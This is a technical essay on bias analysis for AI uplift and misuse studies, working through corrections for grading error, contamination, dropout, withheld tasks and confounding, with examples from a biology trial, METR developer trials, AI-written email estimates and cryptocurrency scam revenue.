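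Researchers can test for this by asking graders to guess each author's arm. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the style is revealing the arm. This doesn't prove that the scores are biased, because a grader may recognise AI prose and still judge it fairly. A more direct check is to slip in plans of known quality, some in plain prose and some in a chatbot's style, and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each style. Researchers could also have every plan rewritten in one style before grading, provided the rewriting doesn't correct mistakes in the plans.

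The Active Site team avoided most of the problem by measuring physical samples. A machine counted living cells, and a laboratory sequenced the DNA. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team shuffled samples from both arms before testing them. But even a test that works the same way for both arms can produce unequal error if people can try as often as they like. If a test wrongly passes 2% of bad samples, someone who submits ten bad samples has an 18% chance of at least one false pass. Participants in the AI arm needed fewer attempts to succeed at cell culture, so the controls may have had more opportunities for a false pass. That would hide some uplift, though probably very little, because success required three passing samples in a row.

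### Contamination as a labelling error

In a contaminated trial, the faulty label is the word "control". The simple correction from the invented trial at the start assumes that the share c of controls who used AI succeeded as often as people in the AI arm. Its general form is

true control rate = (recorded control rate − c × AI-arm rate) / (1 − c).

On the cell culture results, this correction does much less than it did in the invented trial.

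| Controls who gained AI's full benefit | Control success without AI | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 |
| 4 of 76 | 54.5% | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.65 |
| 8 of 76 | 53.7% | 1.28 | 0.96 to 1.71 |
| 30% | 49.4% | 1.39 | 0.93 to 2.08 |

(The intervals treat c as known. The first is slightly narrower than the published one, which ends at 1.62, because Hong and colleagues used a different method.)

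Four controls admitted using AI. If only half of those who used it said so, the true number was eight. The 30% row is a deliberately pessimistic case, and nothing in the trial suggests that contamination was that common.

Reversing the calculation shows how much contamination it would take to hide an effect of a given size. For the true risk ratio in cell culture to be 2.0, about 61% of the controls would have had to gain AI's full benefit. Going by the trial's central estimate, then, contamination alone almost certainly did not hide a doubling. Contamination and chance together still could have, since the upper limit in the last row is 2.08.

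Every lower limit in the table stays below 1. If AI makes no difference, contaminated controls do no better than other controls, so the recorded risk ratio will be close to 1 however many controls are contaminated. The correction moves the estimate further from 1 and widens the interval, so it cannot turn an inconclusive result into evidence of uplift. It can also lower the estimate, as it does for the primary endpoint, where the AI arm did slightly worse and correcting for four contaminated controls would lower the risk ratio from 0.79 to 0.78.

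### Did contaminated controls get the full benefit?

The formula assumes that a control who used AI at all did as well as someone who had it for eight weeks. This is doubtful because the four controls reported only occasional use, probably outside the laboratory and with ordinary public models, whereas the AI arm had versions without safety classifiers.

If contaminated controls gained only a fraction b of the benefit, c becomes c × b in the formula. Four controls with a quarter of the benefit each count as one control with all of it, and the risk ratio for cell culture moves only from 1.246 to 1.250.

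The amount of use may be a poor guide to b, because heavier users in the AI arm were not clearly more successful. One explanation is that a few good answers early on provide most of the help, in which case occasional users could gain nearly the full benefit. Another is that AI helped very little with cell culture, in which case contamination hardly matters. A contaminated control who turned to a chatbot only when badly stuck might even gain more per question than the average member of the AI arm. A range for b from near zero to one seems more defensible than any single value.

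The formula also assumes that, without AI, the rule-breakers would have done as well as other controls. Excluding them instead assumes that the remaining controls represent everyone in the arm. Exclusion gives a risk ratio of 1.30 if all four rule-breakers succeeded at cell culture and 1.18 if all four failed. It can therefore move the estimate in either direction, whereas the correction formula can only raise it when the observed ratio is above 1.

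Labels can be wrong in the AI arm too. Some of its members used almost no AI over the eight weeks. Whether this is an error depends on the estimand. If the question is what happens when people get access to AI, those who ignore it belong in the AI arm, because some people with access always will. If the question is what AI does for people who use it, they are mislabelled. Suppose a share a of the AI arm in effect went without AI, a share c of the controls used it fully, and both groups were otherwise typical. The recorded difference between the arms is then

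(1 − a − c) × the true difference between using AI and not using it.

Grading error shrinks a difference in much the same way, by the factor Se + Sp − 1. If 10% of the AI arm had made no real use of AI and four controls had made full use of it, correcting for this would raise the gap in cell culture from 13.6 to 16.0 percentage points and the risk ratio from 1.25 to 1.29. The 10% is invented, and it is a strong assumption that non-users are typical, since people may stop using a tool because they are doing well without it or because they have given up.

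### Estimating how many malicious emails AI writes

Misuse studies have no arms to compare, and the measurement is often the whole result. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, analyzed emails that Barracuda had collected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

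No one can tell for certain from reading an email whether a person or a language model wrote it. The researchers therefore treated every email sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as human-written. Any of those emails that a detector flagged counted as a false positive, which let them estimate the detector's specificity directly. They also generated emails with language models to see how many the detectors would catch. They tried three detectors and based their main figures on the most precise one.

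Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Asaf Cidon, one of the professors involved, as saying the team could "accurately estimate the prevalence of AI in real-world cyberattacks". How far that holds depends on the figure. Suppose that 51% and 14% are the shares the detector flagged, and that its sensitivity is 0.9. The true shares would then vary with its specificity as follows.

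| Specificity | Spam (51% flagged) | Business email compromise (14% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 56% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 51% | 5% |
| 0.86 | 49% | 0% |

Correcting for detector error barely changes the spam figure but can reduce the figure for business email compromise to zero. At a specificity of 0.90, 100 business email compromise messages would include five written by AI and 95 by people. The detector would catch four or five of the AI messages and wrongly flag nine or ten of the human ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be false. The comparison between the two crimes is just as sensitive to specificity. In the published figures, AI is 3.6 times as common in spam as in business email compromise, but the ratio would be about 5 at a specificity of 0.95 and about 10 at 0.90.

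These specificities are illustrative, and the detector's true specificity may well be higher than all but the first. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative, and with a specificity of 0.99 the true shares would be a little higher than the published ones. It is harder to know whether a specificity measured on emails from 2022 still applied in 2025, because human fraudsters may have started using grammar checkers or copying the style of AI-written messages that worked. Business email compromise imitates formal office correspondence, so the detector's specificity could be different for these emails than for spam, and researchers need to measure the two separately.

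Sensitivity matters more for the spam figure. If the detector caught only 70% of AI-written emails, with a specificity of 0.99, the true share written by AI would be 72% rather than 56% for spam, and 19% rather than 15% for business email compromise. Emails that researchers generate may be easier to catch than those of attackers, who use other models and prompts and have a reason to avoid detection.

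Researchers have some control over a detector's error rates because they choose the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, evaluate three leading commercial detectors on both kinds of error. For estimating a small share, a high threshold is usually better. If researchers know that a detector misses half of the AI-written emails, they can correct for the misses by dividing by its sensitivity, whereas a small unnoticed rise in false positives can account for the whole estimate.

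The upward trend is more certain than the level in any one month. If the error rates stay constant, the detector wrongly flags the same fraction of human emails every month, so a rise in the flagged share must reflect a rise in the true share. The flagged share rises by only Se + Sp − 1 times as much as the true share. A change in human writing style would also undermine this argument, but it would have to be large to explain the growth in spam.

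It is also somewhat unclear which emails the detector should count as AI-generated. Barracuda concludes that attackers mainly use AI to refine their emails and perhaps their English. If a fraudster writes a message and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, it is debatable whether AI "generated" the email. Sensitivity and specificity have no definite values until someone decides how to classify such messages.

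### The withdrawn ransomware figure

That decision was missing from a widely criticised claim about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and staff of the company Safe Security, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Security researchers ridiculed the claim. According to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how the team had established that AI was involved, and MIT Sloan then removed the paper.

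Much of the confusion comes from how the paper counts attacks. It attributes 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. It also lists eight such groups with the number of attacks by each, from 815 by LockBit to 74 by Funksec, and these add up to exactly 2,272. So the authors classified groups, then counted every attack by a listed group as AI-driven. Under this method, a group that once used a chatbot to draft a ransom note would have all its attacks counted as AI-driven.

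The paper also used loose criteria for listing a group. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, it cites an article whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period studied. Elsewhere, it gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. If automation is enough for a program to count as AI, almost all ransomware would qualify.

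Siegel and colleagues report the 80.83% without a confidence interval. The usual calculation would give about 79% to 82%, but that range would not apply to the quantity of interest, which is the share of attacks in which AI played a defined part, such as writing the code or the messages to victims. That share would be 8% if AI played such a part in one in ten attacks by the eight groups and in none by anyone else, and 40% if it did so in half of the eight groups' attacks. To choose between these numbers, investigators would need to examine a sample of individual attacks with an agreed rule for what counts as AI use, and the paper contains no such sample.

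## Correcting for selection and dropout

Selection is harder to correct than grading error or contamination because the missing people, tasks or crimes have no recorded result. The analyst has to assume what those results would have been and check how much the answer depends on the assumption.

Dropout, non-entry and transport bias need separate calculations. When people or tasks never enter the study (non-entry), the arms stay comparable, but the cases in which AI helps most may be missing. Transport bias can remain even in a complete, well-run trial.

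### Worst-case bounds for dropout

The Active Site trial's risk ratio of 1.25 for cell culture comes from 53 successes among 77 people with AI and 42 among 76 without it. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, two in each arm succeeded anyway. That leaves 11 people with AI and 10 without it who might have succeeded with full attendance.

Hong and colleagues count these 21 people as failures, but if the question is how many people could succeed if they were as persistent as an attacker, the results for these 21 are unknown. Worst-case bounds come from filling in those missing results with the most extreme values possible.

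| Assumption about the 21 people | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| They would have matched regular attenders in their own arm | 80.2% | 63.5% | 1.26 |
| Only the ten controls would have succeeded | 68.8% | 68.4% | 1.01 |
| Only the 11 people with AI would have succeeded | 83.1% | 55.3% | 1.50 |

Ignoring random error, the risk ratio therefore lies between 1.01 and 1.50, whatever the dropouts would have done. Combining the lower confidence limit of the lowest case with the upper confidence limit of the highest case gives a range of 0.81 to 1.89, compared with the published confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.62.

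The extremes are hard to believe. A ratio of 1.01 requires all ten controls to succeed and all 11 people with AI to fail, although 80% of regular attenders with AI succeeded. Two people in the AI arm also withdrew within 48 hours without opening the AI tools, so experience with them can't explain why those two left.

Rare outcomes produce much wider bounds. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, none of them irregular attenders, and the same method gives a risk ratio between 0.23 and 3.4. The upper figure assumes that all 13 irregular attenders in the AI arm would have completed the tasks, although only four of the 64 regular attenders in that arm did. It is more informative to limit how well irregular attenders could have done. If those with AI would have succeeded at twice the rate of regular attenders, and none of those without it would have succeeded, the risk ratio would be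 1.1.

### Why analysing regular attenders is not a remedy

The result for regular attenders (risk ratio 1.28, p = 0.025) may still be biased by dropout, because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in, and AI may have influenced that decision.

Suppose that AI has no effect on success. Each arm has 80 strong participants, of whom 70% succeed, and 20 weak ones, of whom 10% would succeed if they stayed. The weak controls all quit, but AI keeps all the weak participants in its arm from quitting. Among those who stay, 70% succeed without AI and 58% with it, so AI appears to reduce success by about a sixth. If AI instead made the weak participants quit while the weak controls stayed, it would appear to help.

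The Active Site trial had similar numbers of irregular attenders in its two arms (13 and 12), but this is only partly reassuring because people in each arm could have left for different reasons. The trial also counted people as regular attenders if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early, so success could get someone into the analysis. This hardly matters here because at most nine people could have finished all five tasks, but the same rule could distort a trial with easier tasks.

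The p-value also looks stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, in which only results in AI's favour count as evidence of an effect. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. The one-sided test was legitimate because they specified it in advance, but they also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

Dropout also affects their finding on speed. The AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02). To calculate this, Hong and colleagues stopped counting people when they left, a technique called censoring. It assumes that those who left would have succeeded at the same rate as those who remained in their arm. If the people who left the AI arm were unusually weak, and those who left the control arm were not, six days would be an overestimate.

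### Narrowing the range with Lee bounds

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, narrow the range by estimating AI's effect only on participants who would stay in the trial whichever arm they were in. These participants may resemble a persistent attacker more than the dropouts do.

The method assumes that assignment can affect attendance in only one direction. In the Active Site trial, 84.2% of controls and 83.1% of the AI arm attended regularly, so the method would assume that being given AI caused a few people to leave and caused no one to stay who would otherwise have left. The 64 regular attenders in the control arm would then include a surplus of people who would have left if given AI. The surplus is (84.2 − 83.1) / 84.2, or 1.3% of the 64, which is slightly less than one person.

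Nobody knows who that person is, so the analyst runs the calculation twice, removing 0.83 of a success from the control arm the first time and 0.83 of a failure the second. The control success rate becomes 62.0% in the first case and 63.3% in the second. Dividing the AI arm's 79.7% by each rate gives a risk ratio between 1.26 and 1.29, before accounting for random error.

This range is narrow only because it rests on a strong assumption, that AI access pushed everyone's dropout in the same direction. AI could easily have kept some struggling participants going while frustrating others, and the two effects would nearly cancel in the attendance figures. Without the assumption, the bounds for people who would stay in either arm widen to about 0.96 to 1.85. An analyst who reports Lee bounds should therefore defend the assumption with evidence, such as exit interviews.

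### Developers who would not work without AI

Non-entry has been a bigger problem than dropout in trials of software developers. METR ran its first such trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial measured how long each task took, so shorter times indicated uplift.

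METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it did not trust them.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
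| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants in the second trial said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, but the share of tasks they held back is unknown. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

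Randomisation can't fix this because developers withhold the tasks before anyone assigns them. The comparison remains fair for the tasks developers submitted, but it leaves out those on which they expected AI to help most. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, which probably made developers choosier, so better AI doesn't fully explain their growing reluctance.

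The second trial also had dropout. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the measured time without AI would be too short, and the trial would underestimate the speedup. Developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

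Selection had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the 19% slowdown may also be too pessimistic, and the change between the two trials reflects both better tools and stronger selection.

### Modelling the missing tasks

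A selection model combines the tasks in the trial with an assumption about those outside it. For times, it is easiest to work with logarithms, because a halving and a doubling are then equal and opposite. Let m be the share of all tasks that developers withheld. For each kind of task, let the time ratio be the time with AI divided by the time without it. Then

log(overall ratio) = (1 − m) × log(ratio for submitted tasks) + m × log(ratio for withheld tasks).

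New developers in METR's second trial took 4% less time with AI, a ratio of 0.96. If they withheld 30% of their tasks, and AI would have cut the time on those by 40% (a ratio of 0.60), the overall log ratio would be 0.7 × (−0.041) + 0.3 × (−0.511) = −0.182, which converts back to a ratio of 0.83. The estimated saving would then rise from 4% to 17%.

| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves 20% on them | AI saves 40% | AI saves 90% |
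|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 8% | 23% |
| 30% | 9% | 17% | 51% |
| 50% | 12% | 24% | 69% |

The last column corresponds to the developer who expected to need two hours instead of 20. It is hard to believe that a large share of tasks were like that. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. METR also thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks, so the bottom row is an extreme case.

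Before assignment, developers in METR's trial predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. In an informal reanalysis of the public data, the actual saving was about 12% on tasks where they had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. If the withheld tasks resembled the first group, the correction would raise the 4% only to between 6% and 8%. The 40% assumption therefore requires withheld tasks to be much better suited to AI than the most promising tasks that developers submitted. They may have been, since developers withheld them for that reason, but the trial can't show whether they were.

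The same reanalysis estimated a larger saving by allowing for missing developers as well. It started from a 6% saving across the whole sample, assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and assigned the missing ones savings near the top of the observed range, where the most successful developer had an estimated saving of 25%. The adjusted overall saving was 20%. This falls between the selection model's 17% and 24%, but the agreement is weak support because both calculations depend on assumed values for the missing work.

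The analyst can account for missing developers by applying the formula a second time. If the saving after correcting for tasks is 17%, and a fifth of all developers stayed away but would have saved 40%, the total saving becomes 22%. The formula also shows that the 19% slowdown in the first trial was fragile. It would have disappeared if developers had withheld a quarter of their tasks and AI would have saved 40% on those.

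An easy mistake is to treat the assumed values as known, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. With 30% of tasks withheld and a 40% saving on them, the interval for new developers runs from 9% to 23% shorter, whereas the original ran from 15% shorter to 9% longer. The corrected result looks precise and clearly positive because the analyst has replaced nearly a third of the data with an assumed number that has no error attached. A fair interval has to include uncertainty about both the withheld share, m, and the saving.

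Second, averaging logarithms gives every task equal weight. If the 30% of tasks that are withheld take three times as long as the others, they account for 56% of the hours. The saving in total hours would then be about 24% under the same assumptions, compared with 17% for a typical task. An employer would probably care more about total hours.

### Estimates that select in the other direction

METR has also studied records of people using AI, which omit the work people do without it. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time staff actually spent gave time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

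The analysis treats these factors as a soft upper bound on each person's uplift. People use coding agents where they expect them to help, so the transcripts overrepresent the tasks that a trial like METR's tends to lose. If someone is four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and no faster for the other half, the overall factor is (4 × 4 + 1 × 4) / 8 = 2.5. The estimates also have measurement problems. METR checked the language model against only 34 human estimates, and the model's estimate was longer than the human's in most cases.

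People also do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows why the measured uplift then depends on which tasks are counted. For example, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for code changes, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes. The old set of tasks used to take eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 33%. The new set would have taken 12 hours and now takes eight, an uplift of 50%. If the engineer divides their time sensibly, the gain in the value of the work is between these two figures.

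The gap widens as AI helps more with some tasks than with others. In a second example, where code changes become five times as fast, the uplift is 67% measured on old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on new tasks. A selection model for the developer trials therefore has to specify whether the missing tasks include those that developers would take on only because AI made them quick.

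Surveys cover all of a person's work, but they too can be biased by who takes part. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) analyses answers from 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the question, and working three times as fast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if enthusiasts were more likely to answer, the medians are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speedups, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

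A more recent estimate avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In July, METR (2026) argued that an eightfold rise in code merged per day implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and lines written only because AI made them easy to write would inflate the estimate. METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research page, lists no newer randomised trial of developers among entries up to late August 2026. So the best-controlled estimates describe the tools of 2025, while the evidence on newer tools is less protected against selection.

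Long use of AI also complicates any new trial. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers used to be. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 would take the same kind of person 20 hours today without AI. If AI does the task in eight hours, it saves 60% of the time today's unaided engineer would need, but no time compared with the engineer of 2024. A trial that takes AI away from today's engineers is a fair test of how much they now rely on it, but it would exaggerate how much AI has added since 2024.

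### Transport bias

Developers who withhold tasks still belong to the population of interest in their trial. The mismatch is larger in the Active Site trial, where the participants were paid students but the population of interest is people with harmful aims. Differences between these two groups matter only if they change AI's effect, rather than just raising success with or without AI.

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Causal effect on a target population*, derive the size of the error when researchers lack data on such a trait. In the simplest case,

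effect in the target population = effect in the trial + δ × (target average − trial average),

where δ is how much one unit of the trait changes AI's effect. If the analyst has already adjusted for other traits, only the part of the gap that those traits fail to predict counts. The derivation assumes a continuous outcome, an effect that changes in a straight line with the trait, and normally distributed traits with the same correlations in both populations. For yes-or-no outcomes, applying it to the log odds ratio is an approximation.

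Experience in biology makes a good test case because the Active Site trial measured it. Participants scored about 4.7 on average on a 30-point scale, with a standard deviation of about the same size, so a person with no experience is about one standard deviation below the average. AI's odds ratio for cell culture was 1.79, and each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied it by 0.68. For complete beginners, the odds ratio would be 1.79 / 0.68 = 2.6. If 55% of them would succeed without AI, as in the trial, the risk ratio would be about 1.4. The interval for the multiplier runs from 0.34 to 1.36, which gives risk ratios from 1.6 down to 1.1.

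In this trial, each additional standard deviation of self-reported AI experience multiplied the odds ratio by 0.57, although analysts often expect practised users to gain more from AI than novices do. Taken literally, this means AI would give almost no benefit to people one standard deviation above the average in experience, with a risk ratio of 1.01. But the interval for the multiplier runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so the risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. General experience with chatbots before mid-2025 is also a poor proxy for months of practice on a specific project. The result is a reason to let a bias analysis include the possibility that attackers benefit less than students, as well as that they benefit more.

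Researchers can reduce transport bias by giving more weight to participants who resemble the target population, or by modelling how success depends on people's traits and then applying the model to that population. Colnet and colleagues point out that both approaches need data on every trait that matters and a trial that includes people of every relevant kind. Reweighting cannot correct for a trial that includes no one with harmful aims. Guessing a missing trait from the others with a linear formula doesn't help either, because the guess contains no new information.

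The Active Site trial supplies neither δ nor the gap for motive, money and available time, so both have to come from judgement. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people behind the trial, predicts that many critical threat models will need trials that are substantially harder to design and run, which suggests that better data will be hard to get.

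### Misuse counts depend on who looks

In observational misuse studies, the people of concern are in the population but usually missing from the records. A case enters the count only if somebody detects it and then reports it:

recorded cases = true cases × share detected × share of those reported.

Suppose company A has 1,000 malicious users and detects 40% of them, while company B has 4,000 and detects 5%. If both report every user they detect, company A reports 400 cases and company B reports 200. A reader who compared only these reports would conclude that company A had more malicious users, when it had a quarter as many.

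AI companies' threat reports are also subject to selection, because they describe accounts that a company found, investigated and chose to write about. A rise in the number of accounts from one report to the next could mean more misuse, more investigators, a better classifier or a new decision to publish. The reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

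One company's decision to search its data can produce most of a national count. In the United States, companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Most of the AI-related reports for 2025 reportedly came from a single company that was scanning data for training its models. Such a scan can find old images collected from the internet, so these reports are weak evidence of how many people use AI to create new ones. They still concern real material and may be important for other reasons.

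Suppose a hotline receives 100,000 reports in one year and a million in the next, but 900,000 of the second year's reports come from one company's first scan. The total rises tenfold even though the number from everyone else has not changed. Analysts can guard against this by comparing only organisations that reported in both years, and by dividing the cases found by the number of accounts or files searched. Regularly checking randomly chosen accounts would be better still, because analysts could also estimate how much misuse the usual detection misses.

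Selection can distort estimates of how useful AI is to criminals, as well as counts of how many use it. Suppose investigators compare fraud attempts with and without AI and record which succeeded. Let S be the probability that an attempt enters their records. The true odds ratio is

observed odds ratio × (S for AI failures × S for non-AI successes) / (S for AI successes × S for non-AI failures).

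In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed with AI and 100 of 1,000 succeed without it, so AI makes no difference. Investigators learn of 10% of failures in both groups, 20% of successes without AI, and 40% of successes with AI, because victims and journalists find these more remarkable. Their records contain 40 successes and 90 failures with AI, and 20 successes and 90 failures without it, so the observed odds ratio is 2.0. Multiplying it by the correction factor, (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.5, gives the true odds ratio of 1.0.

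The formula also shows when selection leaves the odds ratio unbiased. If investigators hear about successes more often than failures, by the same factor with and without AI, the four probabilities cancel and the odds ratio is correct. It is also correct if they hear about AI cases twice as often as non-AI cases, whatever the outcome. The odds ratio is biased when success changes the chance of being noticed by a different factor in the two groups. The risk ratio can be biased even when that factor is the same in both groups.

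An AI company's own records usually can't support this correction. They contain no attempts by people who worked without AI, so two of the four probabilities are zero and the formula is undefined. To estimate what AI adds to crime, researchers need a source that records cases both with and without AI, such as police files or victim surveys, and some evidence of how often each kind is recorded.

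## Correcting for confounding

Criminals who use AI may differ from those who don't, so comparing crimes committed with and without AI could give a wrong estimate of how much AI helps, even if every crime were recorded. For example, a well-funded fraud ring can afford both AI tools and better staff, who would bring in more victims even without AI.

Confounding affects other comparisons too. In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed over the period can look like an effect of AI. When analysts compare a trial of last year's model with a trial of this year's, nobody has randomised people between the two trials. Confounding can also arise within the AI arm of a randomised trial, because participants choose how much to use the AI.

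### Adjusting for one confounder

The simplest confounder is a yes-or-no trait, such as whether a scam operation is well established. Suppose that established operations earn R times as much as new ones, with or without AI. They make up a share p₁ of the operations that use AI and a share p₀ of the others. If new operations earn k on average, a group in which a share p is established earns (1 − p)k + pRk, or k[1 + p(R − 1)]. Even if AI has no effect, the average revenue of the two groups will therefore differ by

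bias factor = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)].

Cornfield and his colleagues used this fraction for smoking and lung cancer. Dividing an observed ratio by it gives an estimate of the remaining effect. The formula works for averages, such as average revenue, as well as probabilities.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, made a widely reported comparison of scams. Burns Koven (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented it to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Operations with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors, which sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for operations without such payments. The ratio is 4.45, which Chainalysis rounds to 4.5.

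Burns Koven infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But the figures compare different operations, not the same operation with and without AI.

Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a fraud-detection product, Alterya, and in the testimony it asks Congress to have regulators encourage the use of such tools, naming Alterya as an example. This is a reason to examine the causal claim closely, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

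Suppose that 80% of the AI-linked operations and 20% of the others are well established, and that established operations earn ten times as much as new ones. The bias factor is (1 + 0.8 × 9) / (1 + 0.2 × 9) = 8.2 / 2.8 = 2.9, and the ratio falls from 4.45 to 1.5, so most of the original gap comes from comparing a mostly established group with a mostly new one. Under these assumptions, a new operation earns about $257,000 without AI and $390,000 with it, while an established one earns $2.6 million without AI and $3.9 million with it.

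Here is the corrected ratio under other assumptions.

| Share established (AI-linked / other) | Established earn 3 times as much | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 80% / 20% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.9 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The bias factor cannot exceed p₁/p₀. In the top row, p₁/p₀ is 1.5, so the corrected ratio stays near 3 no matter how much established operations earn. In the bottom row, a tenfold difference in earnings is enough to remove the effect of AI entirely.

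These shares are invented, but Chainalysis's other figures suggest that a tenfold difference in earnings is not extreme. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits (ready-made packages for setting up fake websites) are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. For scams that buy social media accounts in bulk, the figure is 238. Some phishing kits probably cost less than $500, according to the Chainalysis report that Asia Times republished. A cheap kit may be very useful, but it is hard to believe that it multiplies an otherwise identical operation's revenue by 688. More likely, traceable purchases of any kind indicate a large, professional operation.

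One possible confounder is how long an operation has been running, since older operations have had more time both to collect money and to buy tools. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AI-linked operations also had a higher median revenue per day ($4,838 against $518). Size is harder to rule out. A larger operation makes more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to find one that went to an AI vendor. (Many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so the comparison group contains AI users too, which by itself would usually make the gap look smaller.)

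Correcting for a confounder can make an estimate less accurate if the assumptions behind the correction are badly wrong. *Application of quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in cost–effectiveness modelling* tested two correction methods on simulated data from cancer patients, where the true effect was known. The methods removed 74% and 81% of the bias in the estimated cost per unit of health gained when information about the confounder was good, and 66% and 52% when it was poor. When the assumptions were badly wrong, including one with the wrong sign, the corrected estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

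### The E-value

Instead of guessing, analysts can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) define the E-value as the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the exposure (here, AI use) and the outcome to do this.

Let A be how many times as common the trait is among AI users as among others. Whatever the exact shares, the bias factor cannot exceed

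A × R / (A + R − 1).

To find the E-value, set A and R to the same number, E, and set the limit equal to the observed risk ratio, RR. This gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the scam comparison, the E-value is 4.45 + √(4.45 × 3.45) = 8.4. A trait that was 8.4 times as common among AI-linked operations, and that multiplied revenue by 8.4, could be just enough to explain the whole gap. If the trait was only six times as common, it would have to multiply revenue by about 14. For the ninefold risk of lung cancer in Cornfield's example, the E-value is 17.5.

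Even when the E-value is 8.4, several weaker confounders can together explain the whole gap. Suppose that three unrelated traits, such as experience, funding and access to money launderers, are each present in 60% of AI-linked operations and 20% of others, and that each multiplies revenue by 3.5. Each trait has a bias factor of 1.67. Their combined bias factor is 1.67³ = 4.6, which is enough to explain the gap, although each trait's association with AI use (a ratio of 3) and with revenue (a ratio of 3.5) is far below 8.4.

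Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warn that automated E-values may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding, and that other biases may still undermine the result. They recommend systematically assessing how the study handled known confounders and running sensitivity analyses with careful assumptions.

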